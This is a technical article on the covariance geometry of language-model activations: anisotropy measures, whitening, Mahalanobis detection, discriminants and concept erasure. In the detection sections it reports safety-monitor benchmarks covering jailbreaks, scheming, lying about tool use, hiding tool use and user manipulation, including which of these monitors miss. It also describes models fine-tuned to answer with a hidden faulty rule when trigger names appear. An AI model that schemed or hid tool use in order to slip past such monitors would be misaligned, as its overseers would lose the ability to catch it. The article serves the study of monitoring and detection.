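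Results from a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, follow a similar pattern. To find directions that separate harmful prompts from safe ones, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, multiplied the difference between the two group means at each layer by an inverse covariance matrix. Their F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, was 61.3 with the raw inverse. It rose to 85.2 with a diagonal matrix, 86.0 with a ridge and 86.3 with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. In a second comparison, apparently limited to 100 training examples, the ridge scored 81.7 and Ledoit–Wolf 79.6. An automatic formula for α is designed to minimize the error in the matrix as a whole, which need not give the best result on a particular task.

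On their task, Mohammad and Bayazıt also tried the difference of means with no covariance matrix, and scored only 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than with a well-estimated ellipsoid. A badly estimated ellipsoid lowered the score by about 25 points. The energy scores in the table also beat the unrepaired ellipsoid on all four datasets. A researcher with few samples may do better to ignore the shape of the cloud than to use a raw estimate of it.

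### Low-rank-plus-diagonal models

Shrinkage keeps every axis that the sample suggests, including those that are mostly noise. Another approach is to assume in advance that the cloud has only a few important directions of joint variation. A low-rank-plus-diagonal model writes the covariance matrix as

Σ ≈ WWᵀ + D

where W has d rows and k columns, with k much smaller than d, and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. It treats each activation vector as the mean, plus a combination of k shared directions, plus independent noise in each coordinate. Statisticians call this factor analysis.

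With 4,096 dimensions and k = 10, the model has about 45,000 numbers to estimate instead of 8.4 million. The noise variances in D keep the variance in every direction above zero, so the covariance matrix always has an inverse, and computing it only requires inverting a k × k matrix.

If all the entries of D are equal, the fit keeps the k largest eigenvalues of the estimated matrix and their axes, and replaces the remaining eigenvalues with their average. This suits a cloud with ten long axes and thousands of short, roughly equal ones, but not one whose eigenvalues decline gradually, because any choice of k then flattens real differences among the remaining axes. A larger k preserves more of these differences but also keeps more sampling noise. Researchers can choose k by fitting the model to part of the data with each candidate value and checking how probable the rest of the data is under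 each fit.

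## What the ellipsoids of trained language models look like

In trained language models, a few axes of the ellipsoid are usually much longer than the rest, and its centre is often far from zero. Researchers call both properties anisotropy, although a cloud can have one without the other.

### Measures of uneven spread

Most measures of anisotropy start from the share of the total variance along each principal axis, pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …). The simplest is p₁, the share on the longest axis. In terms of these shares, the participation ratio is 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …). Effective rank uses their entropy, which is higher when the shares are more equal:

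effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

If k axes have equal variance and the others have none, the participation ratio and the effective rank both equal k.

Suppose a cloud has one eigenvalue of 90 and ten eigenvalues of 1, so its longest axis holds 90% of the variance. The cloud varies in eleven directions, but its participation ratio is 100² / (90² + 10) ≈ 1.2 and its effective rank is about 1.7. A low value of either measure shows that one or two axes hold most of the variance, but not whether the other directions carry anything useful. The effective rank is higher than the participation ratio because it gives more weight to short axes. The ten short axes here contribute most of the entropy but almost none of the sum of squared eigenvalues.

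Both measures differ from intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the cloud, allowing for curvature. For example, Song and Zhong found a spiral in positional vectors. One coordinate locates any point on it, even though the spiral bends through several dimensions.

A newer measure, IsoScore*, runs from 0 for a cloud with all its variance on one axis to 1 for a sphere. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, use it in a study of how anisotropy develops. The calculation applies shrinkage to the covariance matrix and then compares its eigenvalues with those of a sphere. The formula has several steps, but they reduce to

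IsoScore* = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio of the shrunken matrix and d is the number of dimensions. Without shrinkage, the cloud with eigenvalues 90 and 1 would score about 0.02.

IsoScore*, like the other three measures, depends only on the eigenvalues. Rotating a cloud changes its principal axes but not its eigenvalues, so all four scores stay the same. A cloud whose long axis separates positive reviews from negative ones can have the same score as a cloud whose long axis tracks punctuation. Bernas and colleagues note that IsoScore* does not by itself identify a unique set of directions that cause the unevenness.

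Removing one direction at a time and checking whether the score rises can miss those directions. For example, a cloud with two eigenvalues of 45 and ten of 1 has a participation ratio of about 2.5. Removing one of the two long axes lowers the ratio to about 1.5, because the other long axis then dominates alone. The score gets worse even though the removed axis was one of the two that made the cloud uneven.

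Average cosine similarity works differently. Researchers draw many random pairs of vectors from the cloud, compute the cosine of the angle between each pair as seen from zero, and take the average. When the vectors have similar lengths, the result is approximately

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ)

where ‖μ‖² is the squared length of the mean and tr Σ is the total variance. A value near 1 means that the cloud lies in a narrow cone, far from zero compared with its own size. The formula contains the total variance but not its division among the axes, so average cosine similarity reveals almost nothing about the shape of the ellipsoid.

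### Three sources of anisotropy

In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh reported that the vectors of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, three early language models, lie in a narrow cone. In the last layer of GPT-2, even unrelated words had an average cosine similarity close to 1. In 2021 William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel traced much of this similarity to a few "rogue" coordinates with exceptionally large values. A coordinate that is large in every vector dominates the cosine. In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations, single values thousands of times larger than ordinary ones. They occur in a few fixed coordinates and at only a few tokens, often including the first.

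These findings concern an off-centre mean and outlier coordinates. A cloud can also be uneven because its eigenvalues fall steeply across hundreds of directions, rather than because of any single coordinate. The table compares three invented 1,000-dimensional clouds, each with only one of these features.

| Cloud | Average cosine | Share on longest axis | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
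| Sphere of variance 1, with its mean 95 units from zero | 0.9 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Centred on zero, one coordinate with variance 999 and the rest with variance 1 | 0 | 50% | 4 | 63 |
| Centred on zero, i-th axis with variance 1/i | 0 | 13% | 34 | 180 |

Average cosine similarity detects only the off-centre cloud, and the measures based on eigenvalues detect only the other two. The eigenvalue measures would give the same results if the second cloud were rotated so that its long axis mixed many coordinates and no single one stood out. Finding an outlier coordinate therefore requires looking at the variances of the individual coordinates.

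Subtracting the mean corrects a cloud centered far from the origin, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation corrects one stretched along a few coordinates. A cloud with a steep spectrum whose axes mix many coordinates needs full whitening, which depends on an accurate covariance matrix.

### Outlier coordinates

Chakraborty and colleagues measured outlier coordinates in eight open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled 2,048 token vectors from 100 instruction texts. On average, the coordinate with the largest variance accounted for about 9% of the total variance (range 1% to 17%), and the top five together accounted for about 19% (range 4% to 31%). If the variance were spread equally in a model with 4,096 coordinates, each would account for about 0.02%.

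These figures also set an upper limit on the participation ratio. The longest principal axis is the direction of greatest variance, so it has at least as much variance as any single coordinate. In the model whose largest coordinate had 17% of the total variance, the participation ratio can therefore be at most 1 / 0.17², or about 35.

To check whether outliers distorted their results, Chakraborty and colleagues clipped the values of the top five coordinates to within three standard deviations of the mean. The ranking of the models by participation ratio and by effective rank did not change, which shows that rare extreme values do not determine it. The test is weaker evidence that the five coordinates themselves don't determine the ranking, because a coordinate with a wide bell-shaped spread has few values beyond three standard deviations and keeps nearly all its variance after clipping.

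The participation ratios were very low. Chakraborty and colleagues report them as a fraction of the largest possible value. For Qwen2.5-14B, which has 5,120 numbers per vector, the fraction was 0.007 with 100 texts and 0.004 with 1,000, equivalent to at most 36 and 20 equal axes. The ranking of models mentioned earlier is stable only from about 100 texts onwards. With ten texts, the order was unrelated to the final one. The choice of text collection changed a model's participation ratio by up to a factor of three.

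Speech models also have outlier coordinates. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski, 2025) studied XLSR-53, which converts short slices of sound into vectors of 1,024 numbers. At the tenth of its 24 layers, one coordinate had an average value of 86. The next highest average was 15, and the median was 0.9.

Cosine similarity still worked well for finding spoken words. The researchers searched 1,000 recordings for 30 words, ten recordings per word, using a spoken example of each word as the query. At the best layer, 69% of the top five results contained the word, compared with 28% for a standard acoustic description of the sound. The recording that supplied the query counted as one of the correct results. A large component shared by all vectors raises every similarity by a similar amount, so the order of the results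 can stay the same even when the values are all close together.

### The lengths of activation vectors

The ellipsoid describes spread around the mean, but many methods also depend on a vector's norm, its distance from zero. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured norms in seven models on text from ten collections, including news, code and scientific papers. The table gives the norm's standard deviation as a percentage of its mean, three-quarters of the way through each model.

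| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (before instruction training) | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 221% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 100% | 21.1% |

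At the last prompt token, the Llama and Qwen vectors have fairly similar lengths. But in a spherical Gaussian cloud centred on zero in 4,096 dimensions, lengths would vary by only about 1%, so even these vectors do not lie in a thin shell. Gemma's vector lengths vary far more, from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. In every model, lengths varied least after the final layer.

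The very large figures for all prompt tokens come mainly from the start of the text. In Llama and Qwen, the first token can have a much longer vector than the tokens that follow. For example, if one token in every hundred had a vector 94 times as long as the others, the variation would be 479%.

Aparin and Gaintseva found that the length of an activation vector carried almost no information about truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity. They trained linear probes on the original vectors, on the same vectors rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the three probes were right 81.6%, 81.1% and 53.8% of the time, and the pattern was similar in their other tests. Length did affect fluency. When they turned activations strongly towards a concept while the model ran, making the vectors 20% longer at the same angle improved perplexity, a measure of how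 well a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8.

### Normalisation layers

In most current language models, attention and feed-forward steps do not work on the residual stream directly. They work on a copy whose length a normalisation layer has reset. Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared coordinates:

y = x / √[(x₁² + … + x_d²) / d]

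The result always has length √d. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become about (0.85, 1.13). After this step, a cloud therefore lies on the surface of a sphere.

GPT-2 and GPT-J use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate. The resulting coordinates sum to zero, so the cloud lies on a sphere with one dimension fewer. Because the cloud has no variance along (1, 1, …, 1), Mahalanobis distance needs a ridge term or a pseudoinverse even with unlimited data.

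Both kinds of layer then multiply each coordinate by a number set during training. This stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. LayerNorm usually also adds a fixed vector, which moves the ellipsoid's center away from zero. Every vector must lie on the surface of this ellipsoid, but the cloud may cover only a small patch of it. The covariance ellipsoid is a different object that describes this patch.

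Before the stretching, the squared length of the mean and the total variance add up to d. If the average cosine similarity of the normalised vectors is 0.9, the squared length of the mean is 90% of that total and the variance between inputs is the other 10%.

Massive activations take up most of the fixed length in the same way. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, with one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1 or −1. After RMSNorm, the large coordinate is about 63.9 and the others are about 0.06 in size. The normalized vector has length 64, so almost any vector with the same massive activation ends up at nearly the same point.

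The residual stream is not normalised, and its vectors tend to grow as the layers add to them. Doubling a residual vector leaves the next layer's normalised input unchanged, but that layer's output then turns the vector only about half as much. This may be one reason that length affects fluency without encoding a concept. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a longer vector has more room for other information about the context, though they do not test this directly. They attribute Gemma's large variation to its design, which also normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward step before adding it to the residual stream.

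### Changes from layer to layer

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the participation ratio and effective rank across the layers of their eight models, using 100-token texts. Both measures fell to their minimum in the middle layers of every model, so nearly all the variance there lay along one axis, and both rose again in the final layers. The Qwen models also had high values in their early layers, whereas the Llama and Mistral models started near the minimum.

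The researchers interpret the low point as compression, with the middle layers reducing the text to a few abstract signals. Very long first-token vectors could produce the same pattern. If one token in a hundred has a vector 94 times as long as the others and always points the same way, that direction accounts for about 99% of the variance. The participation ratio is then close to 1, even if the other 99 vectors point in many different directions. Massive activations also tend to appear in the early layers, persist through the middle and shrink near the end, which matches the changes in the two measures.

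The check with limited coordinate values applied to the last layer, so it does not settle whether the apparent compression in the middle layers mostly reflects a few extreme tokens. A direct test would be to compute the covariance matrix without the first token. If the participation ratio of the middle layers then rose sharply, those few tokens would account for most of the apparent compression.

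The two measures can also move in different directions. In the last layer, effective rank generally rose as the models received longer texts. The participation ratio followed no common pattern and fell slightly for Qwen2.5-14B. The measures can diverge when longer texts add variance along many short axes, which raises the entropy, while the longest axes keep or increase their share.

### Changes during training

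In one image model, training spread the cloud across more directions, though one might expect it to concentrate the cloud along a few useful ones. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-I*, trained a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as tokens, for 100 passes through a collection of images in 100 categories. After each pass, they ran the same 1,000 test images through the model, which gave 197,000 vectors of 384 numbers at each layer.

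Effective rank and participation ratio rose in nearly every layer, and the share of variance on the longest axis fell. The increase was fastest early in training and largest for the final vector of the class token, an extra token that the model uses to choose a category. However, the class token's cloud is not fully comparable with the others because it contains one vector per image, while they contain 197 per image.

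Kapil and Upla offer three possible explanations. Tokens may become easier to tell apart, the model may learn more meaningful directions, or it may store the same information with less repetition. Their measurements cannot show which is right. The result also comes from one small model trained to sort images, so it may not hold for language models, which predict tokens of very unequal frequency.

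The mean of the activations can move farther from the origin while the ellipsoid becomes rounder. Kapil and Upla subtract the mean before computing the covariance matrix, so their figures would not show a growing mean like the one Cao and colleagues saw in Qwen3-0.6B. Average cosine similarity and effective rank could both rise during the same training run, and the model would then become more anisotropic by the first measure and less anisotropic by the second.

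### Competing explanations

The oldest explanation for the narrow cone is token frequency. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final vector with a table with one entry per token. Each training step moves the correct token's entry towards the final vector and the other entries away from it. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly every step pushes its entry away. If the final vectors share a common direction, the rare entries all move the opposite way and end up close together. Jun Gao and colleagues described this effect in 2019. Many models use the same table to look up their starting vectors, so the cone can also affect the first layer.

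Bernas and colleagues tested a different effect of frequency by measuring how far each token's table entry was from its own average across versions of a model saved after the early phase of training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of text-generating models, the entries of frequent tokens varied less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In EuroBERT, the correlation was about −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one. The effect may be weaker in EuroBERT because its developers balanced its training data across languages. But EuroBERT also learned by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and the comparison cannot separate the two possible causes.

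These distances describe how one table entry moves during training, so they do not directly measure the spread of activations over different inputs. Bernas and colleagues connect the two with a geometric argument. They assume that the vectors in a small neighbourhood lie near a curved surface. Such a surface is almost flat close to any point, so moving a small distance t along it changes the position by about t in the flat directions but only about t² away from them. The variance is therefore proportional to t² in the flat directions and t⁴ away from them. If t is 0.1, these are about 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring constant factors.

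Frequent tokens stay close to their averages, so the flat directions hold nearly all of their variance. According to the argument, training strengthens those directions further, especially early on. Measurements of gradients broadly agree. The theory is local, as the researchers acknowledge, and does not determine the shape of the whole cloud.

Nathan Godey and colleagues argued in 2024 that self-attention itself produces anisotropy. The speech model provides some support for this, because it has no vocabulary of written tokens and therefore no rare-token embeddings to push together. In the vision transformer, attention does not make the spectrum steadily steeper during training. The two findings are compatible, because the vision result concerns the covariance matrix, while the argument about speech mainly concerns average cosine similarity.

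Bernas and colleagues suggest that grammar may also account for some of the dominant directions, citing earlier work that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from linear combinations of activation coordinates. Clusters would have a similar effect. The means of ten clusters differ along at most nine directions, so moving the clusters further apart adds variance only along those directions. If a model keeps a small number of categories well apart, its ellipsoid will therefore have some long axes, whatever the token frequencies.

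## Measuring distance and separating clouds with the ellipsoid

When a few axes account for most of a cloud's variance, the ordinary distance between two activations mostly reflects how far apart they lie along those axes. Whitening corrects this by changing the coordinates so that the cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction. Distance then measures how large a shift is relative to the cloud's original spread in the direction of that shift.

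### Whitening

To whiten a cloud, we subtract the mean from each vector, rotate the result so that its coordinates run along the principal axes, and divide each coordinate by the standard deviation along its axis. In symbols,

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

where the columns of U are the principal axes, each of length 1, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues.

In the earlier example, the cloud is centred on zero and has variances of 8 and 2 along the two diagonals. The rotation turns (3, 3) into (4.24, 0), and the division turns that into (1.5, 0). The same steps turn (3, −3) into (0, 4.24) and then (0, 3). The whitened vectors have lengths 1.5 and 3, which are the Mahalanobis distances found before.

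This holds for any cloud whose covariance matrix has an inverse. The squared length of z is

‖z‖² = (x − μ)ᵀ UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ (x − μ)

and UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ is Σ⁻¹, because it divides by each eigenvalue along the matching axis. A common variant of whitening then rotates the coordinates back. This changes no distances and combines the rotation and the division into a single matrix, Σ^(−1/2).

The drawback of whitening is that it magnifies whatever lies in the narrow directions. It divides the values along each axis by that axis's standard deviation, so a shift of 0.05 along an axis with a standard deviation of 0.01 counts as 5, while a shift of 50 along an axis with a standard deviation of 100 counts as 0.5. If 4,000 of a layer's 4,096 axes contained only noise, those axes would account for about 98% of the average squared distance.

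A method may also magnify the narrow directions on purpose. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that tracks how the last token's vector changes from each layer to the next. According to the paper, the clearest anomalies appear in coordinates that barely vary on normal inputs. The detector divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This is whitening without the rotation, so it can magnify narrow coordinates but not narrow directions that mix several coordinates. The signal was clearest in the middle layers of Llama-3 and near the end of Gemma-2, so the detector combines the scores from every layer.

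### Detecting unusual activations

Anomaly detection with an ellipsoid needs only normal examples. We run normal inputs through the model, compute the mean and covariance of their activations, and score each new activation by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean. We flag the input if this distance exceeds a threshold. We can choose a sensible threshold using normal inputs left out of the fit, for instance the distance that only 5% of them exceed.

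Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) popularized this method for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. For image classifiers, they computed a mean for each class and a single covariance matrix averaged over the variation within classes. An image's score was its distance from the nearest class mean. Using the total covariance would have stretched the ellipsoid across the empty space between classes, where an unfamiliar image might well land.

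In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, then showed it pictures of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the ellipsoid distance alone caught 54.5% of the house numbers. The classifier's own confidence caught 32.5%, and ODIN, the best method at the time, which adjusts both the image and the confidence score, caught 86.6%. Lee and colleagues then altered each image slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class mean, which separated familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly, and combined distances from several layers. Either addition alone raised detection above 91%, and the two together reached 96.4%.

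### Detection in language models

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested the method on six language models. For each model they collected about 206,000 safe examples and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the model's response. The unsafe examples included requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. The table gives AUC, where guessing scores 50, and the share of unsafe examples that Mahalanobis distance caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The Gaussian mixture covers the cloud with several ellipsoids instead of one. Only the linear probe was trained on unsafe examples, which were labelled.

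| Model | Mahalanobis AUC | Gaussian mixture AUC | Linear probe AUC | Caught by Mahalanobis at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 89.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.3 | 90.6 | 97.2 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.4 | 94.2 | 99.3 | 46% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 84.3 | 92.5 | 99.0 | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90.1 | 86.1 | 98.3 | 64% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 75.6 | 78.0 | 98.2 | 26% |

An AUC of about 90 is good for a method given no unsafe examples, but the last column is closer to what a user would experience. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, a detector that catches 46% of unsafe requests and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would be correct in fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms. This method and the mixture are each ahead on three models.

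Mahalanobis distance may be more useful as a supplement to a trained classifier. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, which labels conversations safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of bad behaviour. They computed a Mahalanobis distance using the guard model's own activations on safe conversations, and added a weighted version of it to the guard model's score. They also tried adding perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. The table shows the share of conversations flagged by the version based on Gemma 2 9B. Each threshold let through 99% of familiar safe conversations.

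| Test conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
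| Unsafe conversations of the kinds used in training | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| Average of the eight unsafe sets | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| Harmless text in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% |

Adding the distance helped on every kind of bad behaviour, but the combination still missed over 90% of the deceptive tool use and nearly all of the insecure code. The distance's lead over perplexity is also uncertain, because both combinations average 43.1% in another table in the same paper. The gain depended heavily on which cloud the researchers measured. When they used the original Gemma model's last-token activations instead of the guard model's, the average was 39.4%, barely above the guard model alone.

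The Swahili result shows the main weakness of the approach. Distance from a cloud measures how unfamiliar an input is, and unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in their own detector, which measures distances from many cluster centres. When they added harmless text from two new sources to the test, the detector's AUC fell to between 27 and 75, and was below 50 on three of the six models. They fixed this by adjusting the scores with 1% of the new harmless data and 1% of the unsafe data, but that requires knowing what the new data will look like.

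Feng and colleagues reduced the Swahili false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6% by adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's normal examples. The covariance matrix may explain why so few were enough. Suppose a group of inputs is centred at Mahalanobis distance D and makes up a small share p of the enlarged sample. Adding the group increases the variance in its direction, which reduces its distance to about D / √(1 + pD²). If D is 100 and p is one in 2,000, the new distance is about 41. A few harmful examples left in the normal sample would hide similar ones from the detector in the same way.

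A harder test is to detect a change in how a model reaches its answers when the inputs look much the same. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted their detectors to easy questions with names from the first set, then tested them on harder questions with new names from both sets.

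Averaged over tasks, Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 81.6 on Mistral and 74.1 on Llama. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an activation with the density around its neighbours and uses no covariance matrix, scored 84.6 and 76.2. Scores varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the mean score over all the detectors was between 89 and 97 on the arithmetic tasks, but only 53 on judging sentiment and 49 on comparing city populations, although Llama had learned to use the faulty rule in both of these last two tasks. In the population task, the correct answers were all "true" for the easy questions and all "false" for the hard ones. This change could have confused the detectors, but their mean score on the same task was still 91 on Mistral.

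The results depended more on the task than on the score. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Much of the variation followed the ratio of the squared distance between the centres of the two kinds of activation to their combined total variance. No Mahalanobis detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

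### The best direction for separating two clouds

If we have examples from both clouds, we can look for the direction that separates them best. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be their centres, write δ = μ₁ − μ₂ for the difference of means, and suppose that both clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ. Along a direction w, the gap between the centres is wᵀδ and the variance of each cloud is wᵀΣw. A good direction has a large gap compared with the spread, so we want to maximise

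(wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Whitening makes the answer easy to find. In whitened coordinates, both clouds have a variance of 1 in every direction, so only the gap matters, and the best direction is the line between the centres, Σ^(−1/2)δ. To measure how far a whitened vector Σ^(−1/2)x reaches along this line, we multiply the two together, which gives δᵀΣ⁻¹x. In the original coordinates, the best direction is therefore

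w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

This is the linear discriminant, which R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936. If both clouds are Gaussian and equally common, a cut halfway between the centres along w makes fewer errors than any other rule.

The discriminant can point in a very different direction from δ, the difference of means. Suppose the centres are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and both clouds have a variance of 5 in each number and a covariance of 4. Then δ is (4, 0), which has no component in the second number, while the discriminant is proportional to (5, −4), which is 39° away from δ.

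| Direction | Gap between centres | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations | Errors if Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 4 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 19% |
| Discriminant, (5, −4) | 20 | 6.71 | 2.98 | 7% |

The second number has the same average in both clouds, so it would be useless on its own for separating them. But within each cloud it rises and falls with the first number. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first therefore cancels much of the variation within each cloud without changing the gap between their averages.

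The two directions are the same if the ellipsoid is a sphere or if δ lies along a principal axis. Even when they differ, the discriminant may do little better than δ, as in Mohammad and Bayazıt's test on harmful prompts. As with whitening, a small error in δ along a very narrow axis can dominate w.

The direction (5, −4) is also for reading activations, not for moving them. Adding a multiple of it to a vector changes the vector's second number, whose average is the same in both clouds. To get from one centre to the other, we have to add δ.

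Lee and colleagues used the same algebra to justify their detector. If every class is a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, the probability of each class given an activation has the same form as the output of a standard classifier's final layer. They inferred that a trained classifier's activations might be Gaussian within each class. This inference is weak because non-Gaussian clouds can produce probabilities of the same form. Better evidence is that assigning each image to the class whose mean was nearest in Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the classifier itself.

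### Separating many clouds at once

A layer often has to keep hundreds of clouds apart, one for each object or word. Manifold capacity theory gives the number of clouds that a linear readout can separate in a layer. Suppose a layer has N dimensions and P clouds, and we label each cloud plus or minus at random. A flat boundary separates them if every plus cloud lies entirely on one side and every minus cloud on the other. The capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which such a boundary usually exists. For single points the capacity is 2, so 4,096 dimensions can separate about 8,192 points. Clouds are harder to separate than points because the boundary must not cut through any of them.

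SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky showed in 2018 that, for clouds with random positions and orientations, the capacity depends mainly on two properties of each cloud. The radius R is the cloud's size relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. The dimension D is the effective number of directions in which it extends. When D is large, the capacity is approximately

(1 + 1/R²) / D

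For clouds with radius R = 1 and dimension D = 20, the capacity is 0.1, so about 410 clouds are separable in 4,096 dimensions. Halving D raises this to about 820, and halving R instead raises it to about 1,020.

R and D come from the points on each cloud's outer edge that limit where the boundary can go, not directly from the covariance matrix, so a few extreme activations can matter more than they would for an ellipsoid. But for a small solid ellipsoid with many axes, D is close to the participation ratio, and R²D is close to the sum of the squared half-lengths divided by the squared distance of the centre from the origin. The capacity is then roughly 1/(R²D), or squared distance divided by total spread. This is nearly the same ratio that tracked detection in Johnston and colleagues' experiments.

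In 2020 Uri Cohen and colleagues applied the theory to trained image classifiers and found that capacity rose from layer to layer. The clouds of individual object categories became smaller and lower-dimensional, and their centres became less correlated. The same year, Jonathan Mamou and colleagues reported similar changes in language models' clouds for words and parts of speech.

The original theory assumes that clouds are placed independently, which is rarely true of related categories. In 2023, Albert Wakhloo, Tamara Sussman and SueYeon Chung extended it to clouds with correlated positions and orientations. For spherical clouds, correlation between the centres has the same effect on capacity as moving the clouds closer together, and correlation between the axes has the same effect as shrinking them. The second result fits the two-cloud example, where both clouds are long in the same direction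 and a single readout can ignore much of that shared variation.

### Erasing a concept

The same tools can remove the difference between two clouds. In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) to do this. LEACE takes activations labelled by a concept, such as positive or negative sentiment, whitens them, removes the component along the line between the two group centres, and undoes the whitening. With more than two groups, it removes every direction in which their whitened centres differ.

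For two groups, these steps reduce to one formula:

x′ = x − δ · wᵀ(x − μ) / (wᵀδ)

where μ is the mean of all the activations. LEACE measures the concept along the discriminant w and then subtracts it along the difference of means δ. In the example with centres (2, 0) and (−2, 0), it replaces the first number with 0.8 times the second and leaves the second alone. Both groups then have their centre at (0, 0).

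The groups now have the same mean, so a linear readout trained on these activations to predict the concept can do no better than a constant guess. Setting the first number to zero would also give the groups the same mean, but with equal groups the average squared change to the activations would be 9, compared with 5.8 for LEACE. LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any edit of its kind that removes all linear information about the concept.

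The guarantee covers only linear readouts, and only on the data used to fit the edit. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted LEACE to 120 activation vectors at a time and trained new linear probes on other vectors. Averaged over three models and seven behaviours, the probes' balanced accuracy on unseen questions fell from 89.3% to 66.3% (chance is 50%). Removing one random direction instead left accuracy at 89.3%, so the drop depended on which direction was removed. The remaining 16 points above chance could plausibly come from estimating the covariance matrix from so few vectors.

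### A ruler from the output vocabulary

A covariance matrix used for measuring distances need not come from activations. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed one in 2024 that comes from the model's output table, which contains one vector for each token in its vocabulary. They call the resulting measure the causal inner product. For two directions u and v, it is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ_V⁻¹ v

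where Σ_V is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary vectors. No text passes through the model, and a direction in which the vocabulary vectors vary widely may be narrow in the activation cloud.

The argument starts from the fact that the model's predictions depend only on the inner products of its final activation vector with the vocabulary vectors. We could stretch all the vocabulary vectors with an invertible matrix and apply a compensating change to the activations without changing any prediction. Ordinary angles between vocabulary vectors would change, so the model's predictions cannot determine them. Angles measured with Σ_V⁻¹ would stay the same, because Σ_V changes along with the vectors. Under further assumptions, concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are perpendicular by this measure.

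The choice of distance measure made no difference in one recent application. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tried to transfer concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs. They whitened each language's space with its own vocabulary vectors before aligning the two, and compared the result with alignment alone. Whitening gave the better match in 50.3% of cases. Whitening with matrices that had the same eigenvalues but random axes gave the better match in 51.0%.

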